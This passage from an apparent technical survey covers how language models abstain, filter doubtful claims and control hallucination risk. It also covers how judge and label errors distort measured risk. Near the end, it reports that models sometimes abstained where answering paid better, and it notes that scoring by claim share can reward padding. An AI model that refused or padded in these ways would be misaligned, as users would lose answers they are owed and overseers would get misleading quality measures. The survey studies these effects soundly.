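3. Two small classifiers use these states, along with the hidden state for the question alone, to estimate the probability that each source gives the right answer.
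4. The system releases the answer with the higher probability, or abstains if both probabilities are below 0.5.

Zhu and colleagues give 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so the right threshold by Chow's rule is 0.5.

With Llama 3.1 8B, SABER answered 65% of questions and got 16% of those wrong. The same model, given the retrieved text and told it could say "I don't know", answered 73% and got 36% wrong. Part of that difference comes from answering less often, so it is fairer to compare methods at equal coverage. SABER's selective risk was then 19% to 53% lower than that of the strongest prompt-based method, depending on the model.

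The classifiers were trained on labelled questions from the same five datasets as the test questions, while the prompt-based methods had no such training. All four models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the answers were short. The result supports estimating the reliability of each source separately, but it doesn't show how well SABER would work on long reports.

SABER's labels also record whether an answer is true, rather than whether the retrieved text supports it. If the guide gives 1912 for the theft and the model correctly answers 1911 from its training data, a well-trained SABER would release 1911. This behavior suits an encyclopedia, but it is an error in a tool meant to report a document's contents.

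Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, limit the harm that a bad context can do. Their loss compares two answers from the same model:

loss = error with the context − error without the context

If answers are scored only as right or wrong, the loss is 1 when the context makes a right answer wrong, −1 when it corrects a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. A model processes text in a series of layers, and misleading context tends to harm the answer in the later ones. The system therefore takes its answer from the earliest layer whose confidence passes a threshold. If no layer passes, it gives the answer the model would have given without the context.

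A limit of 0.05 on this loss caps how much the context can raise the error rate. If the model is wrong 40% of the time without any context, the system may be wrong 45% of the time and still meet the limit. Corrected answers also offset spoiled ones, so if the context spoils 15 answers out of 100 and corrects 12, the average loss is 0.03, which meets the limit. The fallback is an answer rather than an abstention, so it makes sense only for questions that the model could answer from memory. For a question about a private contract, abstaining is safer.

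### Splitting a long output into claims

A long output is usually partly right and partly wrong, so a checker splits it into claims and checks each one. For example, the sentence "Vincenzo Peruggia, an Italian, stole the Mona Lisa on 21 August 1911 and hid it for two years" contains at least four claims: Peruggia's nationality, the theft, its date and how long he hid the painting. After splitting the output, the checker rewrites each claim to stand alone, as it would a summary sentence.

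The loss depends on how the checker splits the text into claims. If only the date is wrong, one of four claims is false, but if the checker counts the day and the year as separate claims and only the day is wrong, the share drops to one in five. An operator should therefore split text the same way for the calibration set and for later monitoring.

The choice of evidence matters even more. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three automatic checkers, including the paper's own, with the majority view of three annotators on 786 claims from biographies.

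| Checker | Evidence | Agreement with annotators | Time per response | Cost per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | one Wikipedia page | 70% | 0.7 minutes | $0.02 |
| SAFE | five Google searches per claim | 84% | 28.7 minutes | $0.49 |
| BAFE | Wikipedia, then one Google search if needed | 89% | 7.2 minutes | $0.07 |

FActScore did worst mainly because it searched too few pages. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, it rejected a true claim about who directed one of his films because the director's name appears on the film's page, not on Flaherty's. The two more accurate checkers take several minutes per response, so they suit labelling better than live decisions. A system that must answer within seconds needs a faster risk score, such as the model's stated confidence in each claim.

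### Why longer outputs contain more errors

Zhao and colleagues used BAFE to measure how errors change with length. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people, varying only the requested length. The share of supported claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, about 10.5% of the claims in the additional 400 words were unsupported, nearly twice the rate in the short biographies. The decline was smaller for articles on 140 other topics, from 98.1% to 96.9%.

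They then tested three explanations. One was that early mistakes cause later ones, but when they planted an error in the opening sentence, the share of supported claims in the rest of the biography didn't fall (91.2%, compared with 90.8% without the error). Another was that the growing amount of earlier text confuses the model, but a 200-word section about a person's career was equally accurate after 100 words of other material and after 400.

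The evidence best fits the third explanation, that the model runs out of facts it knows well and adds less certain ones. Biographies of 400 words that covered two parts of a person's life were 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate than those that covered only one. An operator can therefore reduce risk by asking for a shorter text or for one that covers more topics in less depth. The study used one model from 2024, so newer models may run out of reliable facts later in a text.

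### The share of false claims or any false claim

The most common loss for a long output is the share of its claims that lack support:

R = 1 − (supported claims / all claims)

The stricter loss is 1 if the output contains at least one unsupported claim and 0 otherwise. As in the earlier 50-claim example, it can differ widely from R. If an output has 40 claims and each has an independent 2% chance of being unsupported, R averages 0.02 but the strict loss averages 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 0.55.

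Zhao and colleagues found that an unsupported claim made the next one slightly more likely to be unsupported (a correlation of about 0.1), with no clear effect beyond the next claim. Treating claims within one output as independent is therefore a reasonable approximation, but error rates can still differ between subjects. If half of all subjects have no errors and the other half have a 4% error rate per claim, the average of R is still 0.02, but only 40% of outputs contain an unsupported claim. An operator should count these outputs directly instead of calculating their number from the average.

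R suits outputs whose claims readers use one at a time and can check, such as background notes for a researcher. It also works well for comparing models, because it distinguishes an output with one error from one with ten. The strict loss is better when a single false claim can spoil the whole document, as in a court filing or a patient leaflet that nobody will review. A middle option is to allow a fixed number of errors. In the 40-claim example, only 19% of outputs contain more than one unsupported claim.

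Padding an output with easy true claims lowers R but not the strict loss. An output with 4 unsupported claims out of 40 has an R of 0.10. If the model adds 40 true claims, such as "Peruggia was a person" and "The Louvre is a building", R falls to 0.05. An operator with a 5% target would now release the output, although it contains the same four unsupported claims and is more tedious to read. A developer who trains or selects models using R alone may reward padding.

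One remedy is to give each claim a weight. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* measures the information in a claim about a person by how far the claim narrows down who that person could be:

information = 1 − log(number of people the claim fits) / log(number of all people)

Calculated from counts in Wikidata, a public database, the weight is 0.39 for "born in London", 0.28 for "born in England" and 0 for "is a person". The paper uses these weights only to calculate how much content an edited output keeps. If an operator also used them in the loss, adding claims that fit everyone would not change it. But the weights depend on how rare a detail is, not how much it matters, so an error in someone's middle name could count for more than an error in their cause of death.

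### Removing doubtful claims

Withholding a whole biography because of one doubtful date wastes everything else in it. The system can instead abstain on individual claims, as the medical system CARE does when it flags doubtful sentences in a summary. The best-known method for long outputs is conformal factuality, which Mohri and Hashimoto introduced and which Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, describe and extend. It removes claims until the output is likely to contain no false ones:

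1. Collect a calibration set of n outputs, split them into claims, and have people label each claim true or false.
2. Give every claim a confidence score.
3. For each output, record the highest confidence among its false claims, or 0 if it has none. A threshold at that value would remove every false claim.
4. Sort the recorded values from lowest to highest and use the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. Here α is the accepted chance of releasing an output with a false claim.
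5. In each new output, keep only the claims whose confidence is above the threshold.

For example, suppose nine calibration outputs give the values 0, 0, 0, 0.35, 0.41, 0.48, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.90. With α at 20%, the threshold is the eighth-smallest value (0.8 × 10 = 8), which is 0.62. If new prompts resemble the calibration prompts, on average at most 20% of filtered outputs will contain a false claim.

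Cherian and colleagues object that this method removes too much. The threshold depends on the false claims that the model is most confident about, and removing those also removes many true claims with similar scores. On medical questions, with α at 10%, filtering with a standard confidence score kept only 24% of claims on average. It removed almost all of the answer to a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine.

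They also object that the guarantee holds only on average over prompts. Suppose 80% of users ask about well-known people, and 98% of their filtered biographies contain no false claims. The other 20% ask about obscure people, and only 58% of their filtered biographies contain no false claims. The overall figure is 90%, so the system meets its target while failing the second group badly. Cherian and colleagues found that filtered outputs were indeed less likely to be correct for subjects that probably appear less often in the model's training data.

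They respond first by training a better confidence score, which combines four existing scores so as to keep as many claims as possible. This raised the share of claims kept from 24% to 39% at the same 10% limit. They then let the limit vary, so that the system keeps at least 70% of the claims in most outputs and reports the probability that each output is free of false claims. For the shingles question, that probability was 63%, and nearly the whole answer was kept.

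The stated probabilities have their own guarantee, which applies within groups of prompts that the operator defines in advance, for example by medical topic. In each group, outputs with a stated probability between 70% and 80% should be free of false claims 70% to 80% of the time. This fixes much of the problem with averages, but only for the groups the operator defined.

The varying limit answers the first objection less well, because the system keeps more text by lowering the stated probability that an answer has no false claims. When that probability is 63%, more than a third of answers will contain a false claim. This may be acceptable if the user sees the probability and can consult a doctor. An operator with a fixed 10% limit can rely only on the better score, and the system still removes 61% of claims.

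Cherian and colleagues also extend the method to other losses, provided that removing a claim never increases the loss. The strict loss meets this condition, but R does not. If one of an output's ten claims is false, removing a true claim raises R from 10% to 11%. Dividing the number of false claims that remain by the original number of claims meets the condition and also gives the system credit for removing errors.

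Removing claims can also damage the text. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* that later claims often depend on earlier ones, as in a mathematical solution where one missing step makes the rest meaningless. A language model can repair the text, but it may add new false claims. Their method instead scores complete outputs. It multiplies the confidence scores of each output's claims, rules out outputs whose product is below a threshold, and can abstain if too few pass.

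If each score were the accurate probability that a claim is true given that the earlier claims are true, the product would be the probability that the output contains no false claim. The product therefore matches the strict loss and, like a product of token probabilities, favours short outputs. Emmenegger and colleagues report more useful outputs than filtering at the same level of risk for biographies and mathematics, with the clearest gains where claims depend on each other.

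### Making doubtful claims less specific

A model that is unsure of an exact date may still know the year. Selective Abstraction, the method in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, uses this to keep part of a claim that filtering would remove. The model splits its output into claims and states its confidence in each. For every claim below the threshold, it writes a series of vaguer versions and rates those too. With a threshold of 0.85, the date of the Mona Lisa theft might produce this series:

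| Version of the claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The theft took place on 21 August 1911 | 0.60 |
| The theft took place in August 1911 | 0.78 |
| The theft took place in 1911 | 0.93 |
| The theft took place in the early twentieth century | 0.99 |

The system picks the most specific version above the threshold, here the one that gives only the year. If no version passes, it drops the claim. The model then combines the chosen versions into readable text.

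The paper tests the method with five models on biographies (FactScore) and on questions about many subjects (LongFact). It varies the threshold and plots R against the share of information kept in the edited text. The area under this curve summarizes the risk across all levels of coverage, so a smaller area is better. Compared with removing claims, Selective Abstraction reduced the area by 21% on average for biographies and by 13% for the LongFact questions. The largest reduction was 36%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies, where the area fell from 0.116 to 0.075.

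Most of this gain comes from replacing claims instead of deleting them. A simpler method, in which the model rewrites each doubtful claim without producing a series of versions, came within 7% to 8% of Selective Abstraction on average and was slightly better in one of the ten tests. A developer could reasonably start with this method.

Neither method can compensate for a model's lack of knowledge or misjudged confidence. For gpt-oss-120b on biographies, Selective Abstraction cut the area from 0.60 to 0.45, so close to half of the claims still lacked support on average. Some of these may be true, because the checker searches only Wikipedia and counts a claim as unsupported if it finds no evidence there.

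On 500 hand-labelled versions of claims, the checker had a precision of 0.922 and a recall of 0.905. If these figures refer to supported claims, about 8% of the claims it accepted were unsupported, and it wrongly rejected about 10% of the supported ones. As with the judging models in question answering, such mistakes largely cancel in an average, but under the strict loss one wrong label can change the verdict on a whole biography.

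An earlier method, tested on short questions in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025), finds the vaguer claim by sampling answers from the model. If a model asked for the largest US city by population answers "Los Angeles" most often and "New York" sometimes, the system looks for a statement that fits both, such as "a coastal city". That statement is true even though the model's most frequent answer is wrong. With this method, a model with 7 billion parameters made fewer factual errors than GPT-4o on a difficult question set by giving less specific answers. Reports of such results should also state how much information the answers contain, because a user who needs the name of the city gets little from "a coastal city".

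### Stopping partway through

Removing and rewriting claims both require a finished output. Bar-Shalom and colleagues designed LEMON to act while the model is still writing. After each token, it estimates whether the model is hallucinating, using the token's probability and the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. When the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops and shows the user only the text before that point. The method of Davidov and colleagues also stops early but replaces the whole output with a refusal.

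LEMON can monitor a model it wasn't trained on, so developers don't have to label new outputs after every model change. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained it on five models and tested it on a sixth, rotating through all six. The models had 3 to 13 billion parameters and wrote summaries, answers and descriptions based on supplied data. LEMON's average AUROC for individual tokens was 0.69, compared with 0.60 for token probability. A probe on hidden states, which works well on the model it was trained on, fell to 0.51, about chance.

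The score also gave a better trade-off between risk and coverage than token probability when the system used it to decide when to stop. Coverage is the share of the content that users see, and risk is the hallucination rate within it. The area under the risk-coverage curve averaged 8.9 with LEMON and 12.3 with token probability, and LEMON did better in 17 of 18 combinations of model and task. LEMON added less than 10% to the running time. But an AUROC of 0.69 is still modest, and a strict threshold will often stop the model when nothing is wrong.

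Stopping also discards everything that would have followed. If the fifth of 40 claims is false and the rest are true, a system that stops there loses 35 true claims, while a perfect filter would lose none. Zhao and colleagues found that an early error barely affects the rest of a biography, so stopping is a poor choice for text that lists separate facts. It makes more sense for a calculation or a legal argument, where everything after a wrong step may be worthless.

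## How the choice of labels changes the measured risk

Mistakes in the labels affect the measured risk and any threshold chosen with those labels. If an operator knows how often each kind of mistake occurs, a simple formula can correct the average. Otherwise, a system can appear to meet its target while its real error rate is twice as high, as a study of database queries found.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

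Suppose a judging model catches 70% of wrong answers (its catch rate) and wrongly flags 2% of right ones (its false-alarm rate). It grades 1,000 released answers and flags 100, so the reported error rate is 10%. If t is the true error rate, then:

reported rate = catch rate × t + false-alarm rate × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives the correction:

t = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

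The true rate is therefore (0.10 − 0.02) / (0.70 − 0.02), or about 11.8%. About 118 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, and the judge flags 82 of them, plus 18 of the 882 right answers, for a total of 100. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as judges.

The same judge can make one system look better than it is and another look worse. Here the judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out at a true error rate of 6.25%. The measured rate is too low when the true rate is above that point and too high when it is below. If abstaining cut the true error rate from 30% to 2%, the measured rate would fall from 22.4% to 3.4%, which is smaller than the real improvement. Even a system that made no errors would have a measured rate of 2%, so it would not appear to meet a 1%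 target.

An operator can also use the formula in reverse. To keep the true error rate at 10%, they should choose a threshold at which the error rate measured with this judge is 8.8%.

### When the correction fails

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that a judge's catch rate (the share of wrong answers it flags) has to be higher than its false-alarm rate (the share of right answers it flags). If the two rates are equal, the judge's flags provide no information about the error rate. If they are close, dividing by their difference magnifies every error in the estimates.

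The judge's error rates must also be the same on new outputs as on the human-labelled sample used to measure them. This is a particular concern for systems that abstain, because the wrong answers they release are the ones the model seemed confident about, and a judge may find those harder to catch. If the judge catches 70% of wrong answers over all outputs but only 50% among released ones, a reported error rate of 10% means a true rate of 16.7%.

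Researchers often have to assume that this condition holds. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a judging model to find similar pairs of comments in reviews of scientific papers. It measures the judge's mistakes on a sample that contains no pairs of two human comments, but uses the results to correct the figures for such pairs. It calls the assumption plausible but untested.

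The share of wrong answers, however, can differ between the sample and the new outputs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that this is an advantage over a common alternative, which adds the average gap between human and judge labels to the judge's reported rate. In a sample where 30% of answers are wrong, the judge in the example marks 22.4% as wrong, a gap of 7.6 points. If it marks 10% of the new outputs as wrong, adding that gap gives an estimate of 17.6%, while the correct rate is 11.8%.

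The corrected rate is also uncertain, because the operator has to estimate the judge's error rates from a limited number of human labels. Let r be the reported rate over n judged outputs, s the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, and let the human-labelled sample contain w wrong and g right answers. If the sample is independent of the judged outputs, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

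variance = [r(1 − r)/n + t² × s(1 − s)/w + (1 − t)² × f(1 − f)/g] / (s − f)²

Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen answers, of which about 24 are wrong. Even if the judge grades an unlimited number of other answers, the 95% margin of error is about 4.2 percentage points. Counting the errors among the 200 gives a margin of 4.5 points, so this judge adds very little. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

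Without human labels, a reported error rate of 0% puts no upper limit on the true rate, because a judge that catches nothing would also report 0%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that carry out transactions in conversation, makes this point about a batch in which the judge found no errors. The judge had caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. The paper also warns that a catch rate measured per pattern can't properly correct an error rate measured per conversation turn.

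### A study of database queries

Text-to-SQL systems let people question a database in ordinary language. A user might ask "Which employees earn more than 50,000?" The model then writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, and the database runs it and returns a table. A wrong query often returns a table that looks reasonable, so it is useful for the system to abstain when it is unsure.

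Researchers usually label a query by running it and a reference query on a test database and comparing the results. A wrong query can pass this test by luck. If the model writes "at least 50,000" instead of "more than 50,000", the results differ only if someone in the database earns exactly 50,000.

In *Certified Against Which Oracle?* ("oracle" means the source of the labels), Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of labels affects the risk of a system that abstains. They used 508 questions about 19 databases and four specialised SQL models with 14 or 32 billion parameters. The model wrote 50 queries for each question, and the system grouped those that returned the same result. It answered with a query from the largest group and used that group's share of the queries as its confidence. The researchers used conformal risk control to set the confidence threshold on half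 of the questions, with a 10% target for marginal risk, and tested it on the other half.

The first labels were based on the single database that comes with the benchmark for each set of questions. The second labels, for the same answers, were based on a stricter suite that adds 24 to 59 databases to each original one. To pass, a query has to match the reference on every database, including the original.

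The threshold met its target under the original labels, with a measured risk of 9.5% to 10.0%. Under the suite's labels, the risk of the same released answers was 3.1 to 10.2 percentage points higher, depending on the model. The researchers also set the threshold on some databases and tested it on others. Across both tests, the increase ranged from 2.73 to 10.23 points. Five other confidence scores, including two that use token probabilities and no database, gave similar increases, so switching to one of them would not have solved the problem.

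The choice of labels also changed how often the system abstained. When the researchers used the suite both to group the queries and to set the threshold, the risk under the suite's labels returned to about 10%, but the share of questions the system answered fell by 14 to 17 percentage points for three of the models.

### Why stricter labels can be wrong

The risk measured with the suite may differ from the true risk. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol examine the 521 answers that passed on the original database but failed the suite. It classed only 26% as real errors and attributed the rest to ambiguous questions (37%), suspected mistakes in the reference query (21%) and unrealistic data in the suite (16%).

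Some of the reference queries were wrong. One question asks for the phone number of a student named Timmothy Ward, but the reference query searches for "timmothy" in lower case and returns no match. The model's query returned the number but was labeled wrong. Liu and colleagues estimate from a separate check by two SQL experts that 17.5% of the 508 questions have a defective reference query.

Two other SQL experts then judged the answers. They ran 1,028 distinct queries from two of the models without seeing the reference query, the confidence score or the automatic labels. They agreed on whether the query was right in 97.9% of cases. The table shows the marginal risk of a threshold set to 10% with the original database.

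| Label source | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original database | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Stricter suite | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| SQL experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

The suite made mistakes in both directions, so its figure was lower than the experts' for one model and higher for the other. The experts rejected 18% and 15% of the answers that passed the suite, and accepted about 63% of those that failed it. The suite's labels were stricter than the original database's but less accurate overall. On answers where the experts agreed with each other, the suite matched their verdict only 74% to 77% of the time, compared with 79% to 80% for the original database.

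The published counts also show that the correction formula can fail badly. For XiYan-32B, the suite flagged 21 of the 93 answers that the experts considered wrong and 36 of the 371 they considered right. For Kwai-32B, it flagged 41 of 94 and 72 of 371. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing a judge's error rates for another model assumes that they stay the same, but here they differ between the two models. Correcting Kwai-32B's results with the suite's error rates on XiYan-32B gives an impossible 113% of answers wrong, while the experts considered 20% wrong.

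The expert figures come from one set of samples per model, and Liu and colleagues had not planned this part of the analysis. The experts found some questions ambiguous, and the table uses the suite's label for those. With other ways of handling these questions and the experts' disagreements, the risk under the experts' labels was still 6 to 12 points higher than under the original labels. The exact percentages may differ on other benchmarks, but the threshold clearly missed its target for these two models.

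### What noisy labels do to a guarantee

Conformal methods guarantee a limit on the risk as measured by the calibration labels. The true risk may exceed that limit, depending on the kind of mistakes in those labels. Liu and colleagues cite Einbinder and colleagues (2022), who showed that the guarantee still holds, and is conservative, under "dispersive" noise, which roughly means mistakes that scatter the labels at random.

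Suppose a label source flips 5% of labels at random, whether the answer is right or wrong. Most released answers are right, so it marks more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. When the reported error rate is 10%, the correction formula gives a true rate of (0.10 − 0.05)/0.90, or 5.6%. The system is safer than it needs to be, but it withholds more answers than necessary.

Lenient labels make the measured risk too low. Many answers that the experts rejected were labeled correct in the original databases, so the threshold was too loose. Sesia and colleagues have adapted conformal classification to noisy labels, but an operator should check whether label errors favor accepting or rejecting answers before assuming that a guarantee has a safety margin.

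### When the score and the label share a flaw

Label mistakes can also make a risk score look better at ranking outputs than it is. Purely random mistakes lower every score's AUROC without changing the order of the scores. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for labels that flip with probability p:

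measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

If half the answers are wrong and 10% of labels are flipped at random, a score with an AUROC of 0.80 drops to 0.74 and one with 0.70 drops to 0.66, so the better score still ranks higher. Random flips lower AUROC more when wrong answers are rare. If only 10% of answers are wrong, the same flips lower 0.80 to about 0.65, because half of the answers labelled wrong are right.

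The order can change when the label's mistakes are related to the score, often because both depend on the answer's length. In the earlier question about the elements that the Curies discovered, a score based on total probability will usually rate the complete sentence as riskier than the incomplete answer "radium" because the sentence is longer. With word F1 as the label and a cut-off of 0.4, the complete sentence also counts as wrong and "radium" as right, so the score agrees with the label even though both rank the two answers in the wrong order.

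In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) evaluated eight uncertainty scores for question answering, using seven ways of labelling answers, four models and four datasets. They also included answer length as a baseline. Length was competitive when the labels came from word overlap or text similarity, but ranked last when they came from models judging the answers. The judging models also agreed best with human labels on 450 answers, so much of length's apparent success came from the word-overlap and text-similarity labels.

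Length can still be a useful score, however. When Ielanskyi and colleagues used the average over several judging models as their reference, answer length still ranked among the top three of 14 scores in 31% of their tests. Longer answers may really be wrong more often on some datasets. A developer should therefore compare every new score with length, using labels that don't depend on length.

Ielanskyi and colleagues also showed how easily a researcher could exploit the choice of labels. For each score, they picked the labelling method that made it look best and counted how often it reached the top three:

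| Risk score | Average of several judges | Most favourable labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Probability of the least likely token | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |

Thirteen of the 14 scores improved. A researcher could get the same effect unintentionally by trying several labelling methods and keeping the one that gives the clearest result.

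Judging models can share flaws with a score too. Santilli and colleagues warn that using the same model for the score and the label may inflate the score's measured performance, because the model may make the same mistakes in both roles. A probe can also learn patterns specific to the source of its training labels. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained probes for long outputs with two kinds of label and tested both with AlignScore. The probe trained on AlignScore labels had a prediction rejection ratio of 0.39, while the one trained on a judging model's labels had a ratio of −0.08, slightly worse than chance. Probes trained on the judge's labels did better when a judge also supplied the test labels.

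Ielanskyi and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, using tasks where a program can check the answer exactly. Liu and colleagues found the same problem in text-to-SQL, which looks like such a task. The database used for labelling also determines which queries the system groups together, and therefore the confidence score. Liu and colleagues took four scores based on these groups, built one version of each with the original database and another with the suite, and tested both versions under both sets of labels. The table gives the AUROC for Kwai-32B when the score is the share of queries in the largest group.

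| Labels | Score built with the original database | Score built with the suite |
|---|---|---|
| Original database | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Stricter suite | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| SQL experts | 0.63 | 0.70 |

In all 16 combinations of score and model, each version did better under the labels from its own source. Two scores based on token probabilities, which don't use the groups, showed no such reversal.

The suite could produce both better groups and better labels, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that the advantage is false. The experts' labels help test whether it is real. Under those labels, the version built with the suite still led by 7.0 points of AUROC on Kwai-32B, compared with 9.2 under the suite's own labels on the same questions. On XiYan-32B, the lead shrank from 8.3 points to 1.5, and a lead that small could be due to chance. XiYan-32B's scores also had an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.58 under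 the expert labels, so the scores ranked its answers little better than random ordering would.

### How to check a label source

These results suggest a procedure for checking labels before relying on a risk figure:

1. Choose the label source and any cut-off before comparing risk scores, and record the choice.
2. Run the system on new requests and label the released outputs. Draw one random sample from the outputs labelled acceptable and another from those labelled bad.
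3. Have at least two qualified people judge both samples independently, without seeing the labels, the risk scores or the reference answers. Let them mark a case as ambiguous, and calculate the risk with those cases counted first as acceptable and then as bad.
4. Combine the results according to the size of each group.
5. Label the same outputs with a second source that works differently, such as a judging model from another developer, and examine the cases where the two disagree.
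6. Test the risk score with labels from a source that played no part in building or training it.
7. Repeat the human check when the model, the judge or the kind of request changes.

Suppose a judge labels 90% of released answers right and 10% wrong. People find that 5% of the answers labelled right are actually wrong, and that 80% of those labelled wrong are. The estimated error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80%, or 12.5%. If they had checked only the answers labelled wrong, they would have lowered the estimate from 10% to 8% and missed the wrong answers labelled right, which are 4.5% of all released answers.

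Liu and colleagues' results include an example of this mistake. When they used the AI audit to relabel only the answers that failed the suite, the measured risk for Kwai-32B fell to 4.8%, and the threshold looked too cautious. The experts had judged both answers that passed and answers that failed, and the risk measured with their labels was 17.2%.

The final report should give the risk under each label source, along with the source used to set the threshold.

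## Setting the threshold for answering

An operator can set the threshold in two ways. If they know what a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention are each worth, they can calculate the threshold from those values. If they only know how much risk they will accept, they need a calibration set of labelled examples to find it.

### From payoffs to a threshold

Suppose a right answer earns G points, a wrong answer costs W points and an abstention earns nothing. If p is the probability that the answer is right, then answering earns pG − (1 − p)W points on average. This is more than nothing when:

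p > W / (G + W)

If a correct answer scores +1, a wrong answer −8 and abstaining 0, the system should answer only when the probability that its answer is correct exceeds 8/9 (89%). The threshold falls to 1/9 (11%) if a correct answer scores +8 and a wrong one −1. This is Chow's rule with an abstention penalty of G / (G + W), where G is the number of points gained for a correct answer and W is the number lost for a wrong one.

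Common test scores also imply payoffs. Zhang and colleagues point out that an abstention counts the same as a wrong answer in overall accuracy, but the same as a right answer in the hallucination rate, which is the share of all questions answered wrongly. Subtracting the hallucination rate from accuracy gives a score in which an abstention counts halfway between a wrong answer and a right one.

| Test score | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention | Confidence needed |
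|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Accuracy minus hallucination rate | +1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | 0 | −1 | 0 | 100% |

A developer who picks models by accuracy alone rewards guessing, because even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. A penalty for wrong answers removes this incentive, but the test instructions have to include the penalty, since the right threshold depends on it.

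As with Chow's rule in general, the probabilities have to be accurate. If a model assigns 90% confidence to answers that are right only 70% of the time, it will answer under +1/−8 scoring and lose an average of 1.7 points per question.

Kotte suggests setting the target for the average error rate to the loss from abstaining divided by the loss from a wrong answer, but this releases too many answers. In the earlier example, half of all requests carry a 2% chance of error and the other half 18%. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of 0.1. Answering every request meets the resulting 10% target, with an average loss of 0.10 per request. Answering only the easier half reduces the average loss to 0.06, of which 0.01 comes from errors and 0.05 from abstentions.

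### Whether models follow stated payoffs

An operator could also put the payoffs in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six 2024 models from the GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 families. The models answered four-option questions from medical exams (MedQA), a broad mix of subjects (MMLU) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

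The score is the number of points earned divided by the number available for answering everything correctly. A perfect model gets 1, and a model that always abstains gets 0. The table shows averages over the six models. In the last column, the model used three separate calls to answer the question, state its confidence and decide whether to answer.

| Payoffs | Questions | Payoffs not stated | Payoffs stated | Three separate calls |
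|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1/−8 | MedQA | −0.62 | −0.57 | −0.16 |
| +1/−8 | MMLU | −0.41 | −0.36 | 0.01 |
| +1/−8 | GPQA | −3.66 | −3.47 | −1.31 |
| +8/−1 | MedQA | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| +8/−1 | MMLU | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| +8/−1 | GPQA | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Stating the payoffs barely changed the results. Under +1/−8, the models would have scored higher on average by never answering.

Wu and colleagues also tried payoffs under which a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so abstaining was always best. The models abstained on only 6% to 42% of GPQA questions. When the researchers offered the same payoffs as a gamble, with no question to answer, the models abstained 93% to 99% of the time. The models could evidently weigh the payoffs, but often failed to do so while also answering a question and judging their own confidence.

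The models also erred toward abstaining when they should have answered. They sometimes abstained under +8/−1, where a model never should, because a random guess among four options earns 1.25 points on average. Under +1/−8, one sampled output gave a confidence of 95%, which made answering worth 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 points, but still argued against answering because the possible loss was so large.

Using separate calls helped when a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, but did slight harm when a correct answer earned 8 and a wrong one lost 1. Newer models may handle payoffs better, but an operator doesn't need a model for the final decision to answer or abstain. A program can compare the model's stated confidence with W / (G + W), where G is the gain from a correct answer and W is the loss from a wrong one. The main remaining weakness is the accuracy of the stated confidence.

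### Training a model to abstain

A developer can also build the payoffs into training. TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method, gives the model a reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a chosen value A for abstaining. A model that maximized this reward would answer whenever its confidence was above (1 + A)/2. Raising A should therefore make it answer less often.

Zhang and colleagues trained separate models with three values of A and found that this hardly worked. The table gives the share of questions answered in two of their nine combinations of model and question set.

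| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed | Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 73.9% | 38.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 72.7% | 43.4% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 72.7% | 45.5% |

Llama answered more questions as the reward for abstaining rose, although a higher reward should have made it answer fewer. In eight of the nine combinations, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points. In a further test, Qwen2.5 answered almost everything when A was at its lowest value, −1, where abstaining is as bad as a wrong answer. Coverage dropped sharply at −0.9, and higher values made little further difference.

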